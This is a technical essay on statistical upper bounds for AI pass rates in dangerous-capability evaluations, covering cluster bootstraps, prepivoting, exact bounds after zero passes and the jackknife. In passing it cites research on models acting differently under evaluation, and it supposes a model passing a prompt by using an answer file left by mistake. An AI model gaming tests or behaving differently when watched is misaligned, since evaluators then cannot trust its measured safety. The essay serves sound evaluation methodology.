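This is close to the bounds from simpler methods that allow for clustering, and far from the 50% that came from resampling prompts at both levels. When the inner level resamples items, it can turn three passes into twelve by drawing the same passing items repeatedly. That is far less likely when the inner level draws whole prompts.

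The evaluator has to take the 99.995% quantile from the item-level distribution, because the item-level bound is the one being calibrated. The standard algorithm takes it from the outer resamples. With prompts as the outer unit, that would correct for clustering twice and give a bound of about 38%.

The repair also leaves none of the improvement in coverage that prepivoting is supposed to bring. *Bootstrap Inference in the Presence of Bias* gives a shortcut for bell-curve cases, which replaces a bootstrap p-value p with Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/m), where m is the ratio of the correct standard deviation to the bootstrap's. Here m is √D, so the upper bound is p̂ + 1.645√D × s, which is the ordinary clustered bound and needs no bootstrap. In theory, each round of prepivoting shrinks the coverage error by a factor of order 1/√k, where k is the number of prompts. The item-level bound's initial error does not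 shrink as prompts are added, so one round only brings it to order 1/√k, the same order as the ordinary clustered bound's error. Reducing it further would take a third level of resampling.

### Prompts at both levels

When whole prompts are the resampling unit at every level, all four standard deviations are nearly equal, and prepivoting can reduce the remaining errors. The theory for independent data then applies with k, the number of prompts, as the sample size. For a one-sided bound on data that meet the theory's continuity conditions, the error falls from order 1/√k to order 1/k. Adding items per prompt changes neither k nor these orders. The cluster bootstrap's variance is too small by the factor (k−1)/k, but calibration removes this shortfall because the inner level has the same one.

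The hierarchical bootstrap, which draws prompts and then items within them, gives coverage that is too high. With many prompts and the suite's within-prompt variance, its 95% upper bound would have about 96.0% coverage. The inner bootstrap level again adds roughly the same excess, so prepivoting would bring coverage down to about 95.2%.

These results assume enough prompts for the bell curve to be a fair description, and small suites can fail in a way that no requested level can fix. Suppose that j of the k prompts have pass rates below the overall rate. An outer resample made up only of those prompts can never produce an inner rate as high as the overall one. Such resamples occur with probability (j/k)ᵏ, so the highest coverage that calibration can reach in the bootstrap world is

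1 − (j/k)ᵏ.

With four or more prompts, this is at least 95% only if at least three have pass rates at or above the overall rate. A twelve-prompt suite in which only two prompts have any passes can reach at most 89%, and the evaluator would see a requested level of 100%. The invented suite passes this check because five of its prompts are at or above the overall rate, but its bound of 50% shows that passing is not enough.

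In Qiu's tests with two software repositories, the cluster bootstrap had 53% coverage. Half of all resamples contain the same repository twice, so at any nominal level above 50% the interval runs from one repository's score to the other's. That interval contains the median repository score about half the time. Raising the nominal level further does not move either end, so prepivoting would return the same interval.

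| Outer resamples | Inner resamples | Coverage with many prompts, at D = 4.44 | Prepivoted 95% upper bound for the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Items | 78% | 15% |
| Prompts | Items | 95% | 21.7% |
| Prompts | Prompts | 95% | About 50% |
| Reweighted prompts | Reweighted prompts | 95% | 24.2% |

The last row is the one-sided version of Lunardon's method. It avoids the extreme bound but still depends on the data including a prompt like prompt 9. If the suite had contained another prompt with no passes instead, as can easily happen when one prompt in twelve is of the rare kind, there would be 5 passes in 120. The true rate in the population with a rare kind of prompt is 10%, but resampling prompts and then items within each prompt would give an upper bound of 7.5%. One level of weighted resampling would also rule out the true rate, with a one-sided p-value of about 1.4%.

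### Fifteen clusters of twenty items

The closest published test of prepivoting on data like these is a simulation by Lunardon, with 15 independent clusters of 20 pass-or-fail items. Aerts and Claeskens (1999), in *Bootstrapping pseudolikelihood models for clustered binary data*, had studied a bootstrap for the same kind of likelihood and applied it to toxicology experiments. Their bootstrap was parametric, so it needed a full model of how the items in a cluster vary together, whereas Lunardon's resamples whole clusters and needs no such model.

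Lunardon generated the data from a probit model, with a correlation of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 between the hidden scores in a cluster. For items with an even chance of a pass, this gives correlations between pass-or-fail results of about 0.16, 0.33 and 0.54, so the middle case is closest to the invented suite. Each test checked whether the data were consistent with the true values of the intercept, a slope and the correlation together. A valid test at the 5% level rejects the true values 5% of the time. The table shows the actual rejection rates over 20,000 simulated datasets.

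| Test at the 5% level | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepivoted score test | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Full likelihood ratio | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Pairwise likelihood ratio, H and J estimated at the true values | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Wald, H and J estimated at the true values | 13.0 | 16.7 | 19.9 |
| Wald, H and J estimated at the fitted values | 23.0 | 21.6 | 20.5 |

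The prepivoted test does about as well as the full likelihood, which uses the correct model. Its rejection rate is slightly above 5%, and the excess is probably real, since the simulation error is only about 0.15 points. Confidence regions based on the prepivoted test would have 94.3% to 94.6% coverage, against 77% to 80% for the Wald regions in the last row. The contrast is even greater at the 1% level, where the prepivoted test rejects 1.0% to 1.2% of the time and the Wald test in the last row rejects 12% to 14% of the time.

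Results on normal data were similar. With 20 clusters of 10 observations, the prepivoted test rejected 5.2% to 6.0% of the time at the 5% level, while the Wald test with fitted values rejected 19.3% to 24.1% of the time.

This is good evidence that prepivoting can stay accurate when observations share a cluster. But it overstates what an evaluator with a single pass rate would gain, because much of the Wald test's failure comes from testing three parameters together. If the clusters' scores are normally distributed, the exact distribution of the test statistic (Hotelling's T²) implies that a three-parameter Wald test with 15 clusters rejects a true null hypothesis about 16% of the time. The same calculation for one parameter gives about 8%, and using Student's t removes the excess over the nominal rate without resampling.

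The table also cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the second level. Lunardon does not report results for the weighted bootstrap without prepivoting, and in the invented suite the weights accounted for nearly all of the change in the bound. The pairwise likelihood ratio in the third row, which uses no bootstrap, also comes close to 5% at the lowest correlation.

The simulated data were kind to the method in several ways:

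- Every cluster had the same number of items.
- The two-item probabilities came from the same probit model that generated the data. A pairwise likelihood with the wrong model could be centred on the wrong values, and resampling would not fix that.
- The average pass rate was about 67%, as we can work out from the intercept and slope. Individual items ranged from 31% to 93%, so almost every cluster had both passes and fails.
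- Differences between clusters followed a bell curve on the hidden scale, with no rare kind of cluster.

Lunardon found that tested values without valid weights were uncommon and treated them as a minor concern. Such values will be more common at low pass rates, because valid weights exist only if at least one cluster's pass rate is above the tested rate. The simulations tested joint regions for several parameters, and none measured the coverage of a one-sided upper bound.

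### A different "double bootstrap"

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial assigns whole clinics or practices to a treatment and measures each patient's costs. Flynn and Peters (2004), in *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, compared a cluster-robust standard error with two bootstraps on simulated trials with heavily skewed costs. They simulated 20,000 trials for each setting, with 6, 12 or 24 clusters in each of two groups and 25 to 100 patients per cluster.

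One of those methods is also called the double bootstrap, but unlike Beran's, it does not estimate its own coverage or adjust the nominal level. It draws clusters and then patients within them, once, so it is a kind of hierarchical bootstrap. Before adding the redrawn patients' deviations, it shrinks the cluster averages towards each other so that variation within clusters is not counted twice. A search for "double bootstrap" and "clustered data" can therefore return evidence about this method rather than Beran's.

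The table is for 600 patients per group and an intraclass correlation of 0.1 in the control group. Flynn and Peters averaged each figure over 15 combinations of distributions and treatment effects on the correlation. The nominal level is 95%.

| Clusters per group | Patients per cluster | Robust standard error | Cluster bootstrap | Their double bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 93.8% | 86.9% | 90.3% |
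| 12 | 50 | 94.4% | 90.2% | 91.6% |
| 24 | 25 | 94.8% | 92.1% | 92.6% |

Both bootstraps improve as the same number of patients is spread over more clusters, but neither performs as well as the robust standard error. Both used BCa intervals, which are meant to account for skewness.

A safety claim needs only one end of an interval, so the errors in each tail are more informative. Flynn and Peters report them for 24 clusters of 25 patients per group and a control-group correlation of 0.01. The intervals should miss 2.5% of the time in each tail. Over the 15 combinations, the cluster bootstrap missed 3.2% to 4.1% of the time in each tail, the double bootstrap 2.8% to 3.6%, and the robust standard error 1.9% to 3.3%. The double bootstrap was closer to 2.5% than the cluster bootstrap in all 30 tails. It was closer than the robust standard error in only three, all in trials where the treatment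 had halved the correlation by making costs more variable within clusters.

Flynn and Peters conclude that 24 clusters per group is probably the minimum for considering the bootstrap, and then only for extremely skewed data. That advice does not carry over directly to pass rates, because they studied the difference between two groups, where most of the skewness cancels out if both groups have similarly skewed costs. A bound on one model's pass rate has no second group, so the robust method would probably do worse. Their results are still a reason not to assume that two levels of resampling are better than a good standard error. In Anglin's simulations, which used 20 people instead of prompts, coverage was also close to 95% without any calibration.

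### Cluster bootstraps in AI evaluations

Some AI evaluations use a cluster bootstrap, and their difficulties are relevant to prepivoting. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI systems that check code for errors, tested its percentile bootstrap on simulated data with the same cluster sizes as its two real datasets, which had 110 instances from 56 problems and 150 instances from 143 problems. The study reports that its intervals for rates below about 10% may be too narrow. In the setting with the lowest coverage, the simulation error was 0.020 with 400 replicates, which implies coverage of about 80%. Even dozens of clusters may therefore be too few at low pass rates. Simulating coverage under the real cluster sizes required no model calls, and an evaluator could test a prepivoted bound in the same way.

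*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) illustrates the risk of dividing by an unstable standard error. It resampled 20 items, each with 84 model responses, to test for a difference in how often models complied with harmful requests. The large-sample test gave a p-value of 0.025, but a bootstrap of the studentized statistic gave 0.18. The estimated effect had the same sign in 99.5% of resamples. A small share of resamples had almost no variation in harmful compliance, and their standard errors became erratic. Lunardon avoids this problem by leaving the variance out of the statistic.

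The study treats 0.025 as its main result. That choice is questionable, because large-sample tests with about 20 clusters tend to reject too often, as the Wald tests in Lunardon's simulations did. The bootstrap's instability is a reason to distrust 0.18, but it does not make 0.025 reliable. An unstudentized bootstrap would have been a useful third check.

Qiu's method widens an item-level interval by √D, as does the shortcut in *Bootstrap Inference in the Presence of Bias*, but it estimates D from other data. This matters most when a suite has too few clusters to show how much clusters differ. On tests of ten maths templates with ten problems each, estimating D from a pilot study of 6 source questions gave 90% coverage, and using 15 gave 93%, compared with 85% from resampling the ten templates. For programming tasks from two repositories, estimating D from the results of three earlier systems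 gave 94% coverage.

The 15-question pilot required 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 for the evaluation itself, so estimating the correlation is worthwhile only if the evaluator reuses the estimate or already has earlier results to compute it from. Earlier results may not help with a new dangerous capability, because if older models failed every item, the evaluator can't estimate the correlation from their results.

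## Pass rates at or near zero

When a model fails every item in a test of dangerous capability, its results can't be used to estimate the intraclass correlation. This case matters because an inability argument is strongest when the model never succeeds. Suppose a new model fails all 120 items in the invented suite. Its measured pass rate is 0%, but its true rate could be higher.

When every recorded result is a fail, resampling cannot show how far above zero the true pass rate might be. Every resample has a pass rate of zero, whether the evaluator draws items, prompts or both, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0. Prepivoting does not widen it. The bootstrap treats zero as the true rate, and every resampled bound is also zero, so the estimated coverage is 100% and calibration makes no correction at any number of levels.

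Textbook error bars vanish too, as Bowyer and colleagues show for some models on a 20-question test of tool use.

Lunardon's weighted bootstrap has valid weights only for rates below the highest pass rate on any prompt, so if no item passes, it has none for any positive rate. The upper bound is then 0% if the evaluator rejects every rate without valid weights, and 100% if the evaluator keeps them all.

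A single pass helps only a little. Weights then exist only for rates below 10%, the pass rate on the prompt with the pass. If the evaluator rejects all other rates, the bound cannot exceed 10%. In the ordinary double bootstrap, 35% of resamples omit that prompt, just as 35% omit prompt 9 in the original suite. Those resamples give a bound of zero at every level, so calibration can reach at most 65% coverage.

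### The exact bound

We can instead look for the true rates at which a clean result would be surprising. If n items are independent and each has chance q of a pass, the chance of no passes is (1−q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 120 independent items, the zero-pass bound is 2.5%. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n. Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), they stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

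The formula is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson bound of 1934. For x passes, the bound is the true pass rate at which the probability of x or fewer passes is exactly 5%. The bound falls below the true rate only when the probability of getting that few passes or fewer is less than 5%, so it covers the true rate at least 95% of the time for every true rate and every n. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the two-sided version to the probability of harmful output. When the sample contains no harmful output, the lower limit is zero, so only the upper limit is informative.

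Statisticians often criticise exact intervals for being too wide. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". For samples of 40 or fewer, they prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval based on the Jeffreys prior. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that exact intervals are still common.

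The criticism does not apply to a one-sided bound after no passes. With twelve independent trials, the exact bound is 22.1%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 14.5%. If the true rate were 15%, a suite would have no passes 14% of the time, and the Jeffreys bound would be too low each time. Any method with at least 95% coverage at all rates must therefore give at least 22.1% here. For 0 of 12, the two-sided Jeffreys interval has an upper limit of 18.5%. Brown and colleagues consider this too small, and their modified version uses the exact limit of 26.5%.

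### Choosing a correlation

The bound of 2.5% assumes that all 120 items are independent. At the other extreme, the ten items on each prompt always have the same result, so the suite amounts to twelve independent trials and the bound is 22%. If the original results of the invented suite had come from an older model, the evaluator could use their effective sample size of 27, which gives a bound of 10.5%.

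The evaluator can't use the new model's results to choose between these figures, because a correlation measures whether passes occur together and there are no passes. The third column below shows the result of putting the effective sample size into the exact formula. Kaur advises against this shortcut, so the last two columns show the chance of a suite with no passes, which is calculated directly from the prompts.

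| Assumed correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Exact bound at that size | Bound if prompt rates follow a beta distribution | Highest bound for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 63 | 4.6% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.38 | 27 | 10.5% | 6.7% | 9.8% |
| 0.7 | 16 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 16.6% |
| 1 | 12 | 22.1% | 22.1% | 22.1% |

The highest bound comes from a population with only two kinds of prompt. At ρ = 0.38, the model would pass no items on one kind and about 44% on the other. The shortcut gives a bound slightly above this worst case at the three intermediate correlations in the table, so it is acceptable for a clean result as long as the correlation is right.

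An intraclass correlation borrowed from an older model can easily be too low. Suppose safety training removes the occasional passes on most prompts, but the new model still passes 70% of items on the other 5%. Its true pass rate is then 3.5%, and its intraclass correlation is about 0.69, much higher than the older model's 0.38.

The 22% bound may also be too low if the prompts resemble one another. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped prompts by the similarity of their text and estimated that common practice overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Their estimates come from four sets of adversarial prompts and two small language models. If the suite's twelve prompts overlapped as much, they would be equivalent to between two and nine independent prompts, and the bound would rise to between 28%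 and 75%.

Texts can be compared even when no item passes. But Llewellyn and colleagues' model also uses the results to choose the number of groups, and results with no passes are misleading. With no passes on twelve prompts, their formula makes a single group the most probable. The model then treats all 120 items as having the same pass rate, which brings the bound back to about 2.4%.

### How official statistics treat a zero

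Survey statisticians have the same problem when nobody in a clustered sample has a particular illness. *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (Korn and Graubard, 1998) proposed what is now a standard method. It uses the effective sample size in the Clopper-Pearson formula, and reduces that size further when there are few clusters. But when there are no cases, the estimated variance is zero and the effective sample size is undefined.

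*National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) sets out how a US statistics agency handles this case. The agency uses the full sample size instead of the effective sample size and sends the estimate to an official for review. For the invented suite, this rule oddly makes a result with no passes easier to publish than one with 12. With 12 passes, the effective sample size of 27 is below the agency's minimum of 30, so the agency would withhold the estimate. With no passes, the sample size counts as 120, and the agency could publish the estimate after review.

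Ward (2019), in *kg nchs*, cites a US survey of visits to doctors in which none of 376 visits by Hispanic men aged 18 to 44 involved a patient with congestive heart failure. Treating the visits as independent gives a two-sided 95% upper limit of 0.98%. Ward also reports 440 visits by Hispanic women aged 65 and over, with an effective sample size of 119, which implies a design effect of 3.7. If the same design effect applied to the men, substituting their effective sample size would raise the limit to 3.6%.

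Simulations provide little guidance on observed pass rates of zero. *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2018) tested seven kinds of interval, using effective sample sizes, on clustered data with true rates of 5%, 10% and 30%. All the intervals undercovered when the design effect came from a simple variance estimate, mainly because the effective sample size was uncertain. A model of the clusters gave better estimates. But the study excluded every sample with an estimated variance of zero, including those with no cases. This leaves out a large part of the problem, since about a fifth of samples contain no cases when there are 30 independent observations and the true rate is 5%.

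### Prompts the suite never included

Suppose that only 5% of prompts can ever produce a pass. A suite of twelve random prompts misses them all with probability 0.95¹², or 54%. In each of those suites the model fails every item, and every pure resampling method gives a bound of zero. The true rate is above zero, so no such method can have more than 46% coverage. In general, if a share π of prompts can produce a pass, the ceiling on coverage with k prompts is

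1 − (1−π)ᵏ.

The formula does not include the number of items per prompt. The ceiling reaches 95% only with at least 59 prompts at π = 5%, or 299 at π = 1%. Kaur calculates that an evaluator would also need 299 independent prompts to have less than a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model with a 1% harm rate.

An exact formula doesn't avoid the ceiling if it treats items, rather than prompts, as the trials. If the model always passes on the rare prompts, the true rate is 5%. The 54% of suites that miss those prompts give an item-level bound of 2.5%, so this 95% bound covers the true rate only 46% of the time. The bound based on twelve trials is 22%, which does cover it. If the model passed on 22% of prompts, a suite of twelve would have a 5% chance of including none of them.

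A clean result is also weak evidence for choosing between two low rates. Kaur measures the strength of evidence by how much it changes the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose that either 10% or 5% of prompts produce passes, and that those prompts produce them every time. Twelve clean prompts multiply the odds of 10% against 5% by (0.90/0.95)¹², or about 0.52. Reducing the odds to a tenth of their starting value would take 43 clean prompts.

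Evaluators can get more evidence from each trial by searching for weaknesses instead of drawing prompts at random. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of a search that would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed search is then as informative as about 4,400 random prompts that produce no harmful response, if the dangerous model's harm rate is 0.1% and the safe model's is 0.05%. But a failed search does not provide a pass rate, and evaluators need to know how often the search would succeed against each kind of model to judge how much evidence it provides.

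The suite may also include a dangerous prompt that produces no bad outcome during testing. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran each prompt three times, with the models' randomness set to its minimum. For several models, a large majority of prompts showed no safety failures. If the attempts were independent, a prompt with a 63% failure rate would have a 5% chance of showing no failures in three attempts. With ten attempts, a prompt with a 26% failure rate would have the same chance. Repeated attempts therefore help establish that a particular prompt is safe, but they provide no evidence about prompts outside the suite.

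### Coverage that moves in jumps

At low pass rates, adding a single item can change coverage sharply because the number of passes must be a whole number. For the textbook 95% interval and a true rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues calculate coverage of 94.5% with 591 independent items and 79.2% with 592.

One extra item has this effect because of samples with exactly one pass. The upper limit of their interval is about 2.958/n, which is just above 0.5% at n = 591 and just below it at n = 592. The intervals for these samples, about 15% of the total, therefore all stop containing the true rate. Coverage then recovers slowly as n grows, reaching 94.8% at 953 items before falling to 85.2% at 954. Coverage also jumps at higher rates. With 100 items, it is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% but 91.1% at 10.7%.

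Brown and colleagues explain that noticeable oscillations are unavoidable for any method that doesn't add artificial randomness. For two-sided intervals, this rounding error is the main source of error. For one-sided bounds, the error from skewness can be larger, and prepivoting can usefully correct it. According to *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009), Hall and Cai corrected one-sided intervals for skewness with Edgeworth expansions, which the proofs for prepivoting also use.

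Those expansions become unreliable when passes are rare. For n independent items, the skewness of the pass rate is

(1−2θ)/√(nθ(1−θ)).

When θ is small, the skewness of the observed pass rate depends mainly on nθ, the expected number of passes. With 120 items, the skewness is 0.24 at a true rate of 10% and 0.90 at 1%. At 1%, the expansion's correction terms are no longer small, and its smooth curve poorly describes a count that is usually 0, 1 or 2. About 30% of such samples have no passes, which limits any pure bootstrap bound to about 70% coverage even when the items are independent. Shared prompts make samples with no passes even more common.

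### What each remedy assumes

The remedy with the fewest assumptions is an exact bound on prompt-level outcomes. The evaluator marks each prompt as a success if the model passes any of its items, then applies the Clopper-Pearson formula to the twelve prompts. The share of prompts with at least one pass cannot be lower than the pass rate, so an upper bound on that share is also an upper bound on the pass rate. The bound is valid for any correlation within prompts, provided the prompts are independent draws.

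Counting a prompt as a pass if any of its items passes works well when a suite has no passes, but wastes information otherwise. In the original suite, five of the twelve prompts have at least one pass, so the bound is about 69%. An evaluator could instead choose one item at random from each prompt before seeing the results. The twelve chosen items are independent, so the exact formula applies to them. In the original suite, they would most often include exactly one pass, which gives a bound of 34%, but the result would depend on the draw.

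Claims about several capabilities at once need wider bounds. Suppose an evaluator tests ten dangerous capabilities, each on its own twelve prompts, and the model never passes. A simple way to make all ten upper bounds hold together with 95% confidence is to compute each one at 99.5% confidence, which raises each upper bound from 22% to 36%.

Pseudo-counts make resampling possible again. In a clean suite, all the real items are fails, so the bound depends on how often a resample includes Anglin's imaginary prompt, which has one pass and one fail. Drawing 13 prompts at a time gives an upper bound of 2.8%. If the imaginary prompt had ten items and five passes, the bound would be 11.5%. Neither figure reflects any evidence about clustering in the new model's results.

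The beta-binomial model of Bowyer and colleagues uses a prior in place of the missing evidence. Under their stated priors, a clean suite gives a one-sided 95% credible bound of about 13%. The median correlation rises from 0.59 in the prior to about 0.7 in the posterior because the prior treats high pass rates as plausible, and at those rates a clean suite is much less surprising if results within a prompt nearly always agree. The rise is therefore not a measurement of clustering.

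A beta distribution also gives every prompt some chance of a pass. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) points out that an attacker with unlimited attempts would then succeed on every harmful request. The paper therefore adds a separate group of requests with a success rate of exactly zero. That is more realistic for dangerous capabilities, but a suite with no passes isn't enough to estimate the group's size.

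The parametric double bootstrap simulates new suites from a fitted model instead of resampling the old one, so its suites can include kinds of prompt that the evaluator has not seen. With a beta-binomial model, the steps for an upper bound are:

1. Choose a rate θ to test, and find the correlation ρ that best fits the observed suite at that rate.
2. Simulate B suites with those values. Record the share that have no more passes than the observed suite.
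3. For each simulated suite, fit ρ again at the same θ, simulate M further suites, and compute the corresponding share.
4. Find the fraction of these B recomputed shares that are at or below the original share. This is the prepivoted p-value.
5. Repeat for other rates. The upper bound is the largest θ with a p-value of at least 5%.

The simulation has to use the tested rate, because the observed rate of zero would produce only clean suites and a bound of zero. For a clean suite, the best-fitting correlation at every positive θ is 1, because that makes a clean result most likely. The simulated suites then behave like twelve independent trials, and the bound is 22%. The second level doesn't change the bound, because the items in each simulated prompt also either all pass or all fail, so the refitted correlation is again 1. If the evaluator instead fixes the correlation ρ at 0.38, the bound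 is 6.7%.

Even when some items pass, the fitted model may be wrong. For the original suite, a single level of simulation with ρ fixed at 0.38 gives a bound of about 23%, close to the weighted bootstrap's 24%. But if another prompt with no passes had replaced prompt 9, the estimated correlation would be about 0.01. Items in suites simulated with that correlation would be almost independent, and the suites would rarely include a prompt with seven passes.

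| Method | 95% upper bound for 0 of 120 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any pure bootstrap, prepivoted or not | 0% | The suite contains every relevant kind of prompt |
| Exact bound on items | 2.5% | Sharing a prompt makes no difference |
| Cluster bootstrap with pseudo-counts | 2.8% | One imaginary prompt represents the unseen ones |
| Parametric bootstrap with ρ = 0.38 | 6.7% | The borrowed correlation and the beta distribution are right |
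| Exact bound with 27 effective items | 10.5% | The borrowed correlation is right |
| Bayesian beta-binomial | About 13% | The priors and the beta distribution are right |
| Parametric double bootstrap with fitted ρ | 22% | The beta distribution is right |
| Exact bound on prompts | 22% | Prompts are independent draws |

A developer with a 5% safety threshold could pass or fail depending on which row it used. Writing more prompts reduces this dependence. If the 120 items had come from 120 independent prompts, the exact bound would be 2.5%, and no assumption about correlation within prompts would be needed.

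## Checking a bound and reporting it

Depending on the method, the 95% upper bound for the invented suite is 15%, 20%, 25% or 50%. Before publishing one of these figures, an evaluator needs some evidence that the method works on twelve prompts with such uneven results. Economists face the same difficulty when they study a dozen schools or regions. In *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, MacKinnon (2026) concludes that no method is reliable in every case. He recommends computing several intervals, looking for unusually influential clusters, and simulating data that resemble the real data.

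### Several methods on the same data

One of MacKinnon's examples has yes-or-no outcomes in twelve clusters. It comes from a field experiment by Porter and Serra in which some women taking first-year economics met successful graduates of the subject. The outcome was whether each of 627 students later took another economics course. The 130 treated students came from four of the twelve classes, and the estimated effect was 13.9 percentage points.

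MacKinnon tested the hypothesis of no effect with many methods, then simulated 100,000 datasets in which it was true. A good test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis in 5% of these datasets. He ran the simulation with different correlations between students' hidden scores. In a separate placebo check, he kept the real outcomes and reassigned the treatment at random within the four classes.

| Method | p-value | Rejections, correlation 0 | Rejections, correlation 0.25 | Rejections, placebo |
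|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error that ignores classes | 0.040 | 5.0% | 10.1% | 5.3% |
| Ordinary clustered standard error with t | 0.021 | 12.2% | 10.9% | 18.7% |
| Cluster jackknife with t | 0.055 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 0.040 | 6.3% | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| Cluster bootstrap of the t-statistic | 0.102 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The method in the second row, which economists use most, gives the strongest evidence of an effect, but it rejects a true hypothesis two to four times as often as it should. The cluster bootstrap gives the weakest evidence and rejects too rarely. MacKinnon concludes that there was probably very little correlation within classes and the evidence for an effect is modest. The jackknife rejects too rarely in the simulations but too often in the placebo check, so the checks can also give conflicting results.

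This is a harder problem than a single pass rate, because only four classes had treated students and class sizes ranged from 12 to 104. The table still shows why an evaluator should treat disagreement between methods as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence because, as MacKinnon cautions, even two of the best methods can give similar answers and both be wrong.

### Leaving out one prompt at a time

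The cluster jackknife recomputes the estimate with each cluster left out in turn. If p̂₍ᵢ₎ is the pass rate without prompt i, and G is the number of clusters, then

jackknife variance = ((G − 1)/G) × Σ (p̂₍ᵢ₎ − p̂)².

To get a 95% upper bound, the evaluator multiplies the square root of this variance by the 95th percentile of Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom and adds the result to p̂. For the invented suite, the bound is 20.4%, the same as the bound calculated from the corrected clustered standard error and the t distribution.

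*Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2007) compared the jackknife with the ordinary clustered standard error in simulated regressions with ten clusters, half with 10 observations and half with 50. At the 5% level, tests with normal critical values rejected a true hypothesis 18.3% of the time with the ordinary standard error and 9.1% with the jackknife. In a version with equal clusters, using a t distribution with eight degrees of freedom lowered these rates to 8.2% and 5.4%.

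When every prompt has the same number of items, the jackknife standard error of a plain pass rate is algebraically identical to the clustered standard error with the G/(G − 1) correction. Their agreement on the invented suite is therefore not evidence that either is right.

The individual leave-one-out rates are more informative. The rate falls to 4.5% without prompt 9, but stays between 9.1% and 10.9% when any other prompt is left out. MacKinnon advises caution when one or two clusters change the estimate this much, because the same statistical model may not describe every cluster. The evaluator should read the transcripts for prompt 9. The AI model may have found the answer in a file left there by mistake, or it may have a dangerous skill that the other prompts don't require. Unless the prompt is faulty, removing it would hide the most important finding.

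When prompts differ in size, the evaluator can also calculate an effective number of clusters. For a plain average over items, one version is 1/ΣLᵢ², where Lᵢ is prompt i's share of all items, and it assumes no correlation within prompts. In Nadaf's study, where eight of the 83 prompts supplied most of the answers, this version gives about 23. Assuming perfect correlation instead lowers the number to about 9. In the invented suite, both versions always equal 12 because the prompts are the same size, so neither can reveal a problem there.

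When a suite groups its prompts into families, the evaluator has to choose whether to cluster by prompt or by family. MacKinnon's second example has the same structure, with 2,364 pupils at 17 schools in Delhi and four grades in each school. A score-variance test compares a variance estimate that allows correlation across a whole school with one that allows it only within a grade. The p-value was 1.4% from a normal approximation and 6.7% from a bootstrap. MacKinnon preferred to cluster by school, even though this left 17 clusters instead of 68, partly because the results by grade were sometimes strange. He recommends using such tests as a diagnostic, not as an automatic rule for choosing the level.

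### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every cluster in every resample and randomly reverses the direction of its deviation. Cameron and colleagues developed the version that economists now use. For an upper bound on a pass rate, it works as follows:

1. Choose a rate θ to test. For each prompt, record the deviation xᵢ − 10θ, where xᵢ is its number of passes out of ten.
2. Keep each deviation or reverse its sign, with equal probability.
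3. Compute the t-statistic, which is the average of the new deviations divided by its clustered standard error.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of these t-statistics that are at or below the real one.
5. Repeat for other rates. The bound is the largest θ with a p-value of at least 5%.

Twelve prompts have only 2¹² = 4,096 sign patterns, so we can list them all. The p-value is 7.3% at a rate of 20% and 3.8% at a rate just above 20%, so the bound is 20%.

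This is close to the jackknife's 20.4%, and both methods have the same weakness. Reversing signs makes the resampled deviations symmetric, although real pass rates near zero are skewed. At θ = 20%, reversing prompt 9's deviation would give it minus three passes. The adjusted Wilson and weighted bootstrap bounds, which allow for skew, are 24% to 25%.

With few clusters, the wild bootstrap also produces too few distinct t-statistics. Webb's *Reworking Wild Bootstrap Based Inference for Clustered Errors* (2014) shows that G clusters give at most 2^(G−1) different values, ignoring sign. Five clusters give 16, so a two-sided p-value is an interval 6.25 percentage points wide. Cameron and colleagues reported a rejection rate of 5.4% with five clusters, but Webb points out that their procedure in effect uses the midpoint of each interval. Using one end or the other gives rates from 0% to 11.8%.

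Webb replaces the two signs with six equally likely multipliers (±√1.5, ±1 and ±√0.5), so five clusters have 7,776 possible patterns. The table shows how often two-sided tests at the 5% level rejected a true hypothesis in Webb's simulations. Where an entry is a range, it shows the results from the two ends of the p-value interval.

| Clusters | Clustered standard error with t | Wild bootstrap, two signs | Wild bootstrap, six multipliers |
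|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.7% | 0% to 11.8% | 7.0% |
| 6 | 9.8% | 5.9% to 9.5% | 6.7% |
| 8 | 9.4% | 6.1% to 6.8% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 8.9% | 5.8% to 6.0% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| 30 | 7.0% | 4.8% | 4.9% |

Webb recommends the six multipliers for suites with fewer than about eleven clusters. These simulations used normally distributed data, so they provide little evidence about skewed pass rates.

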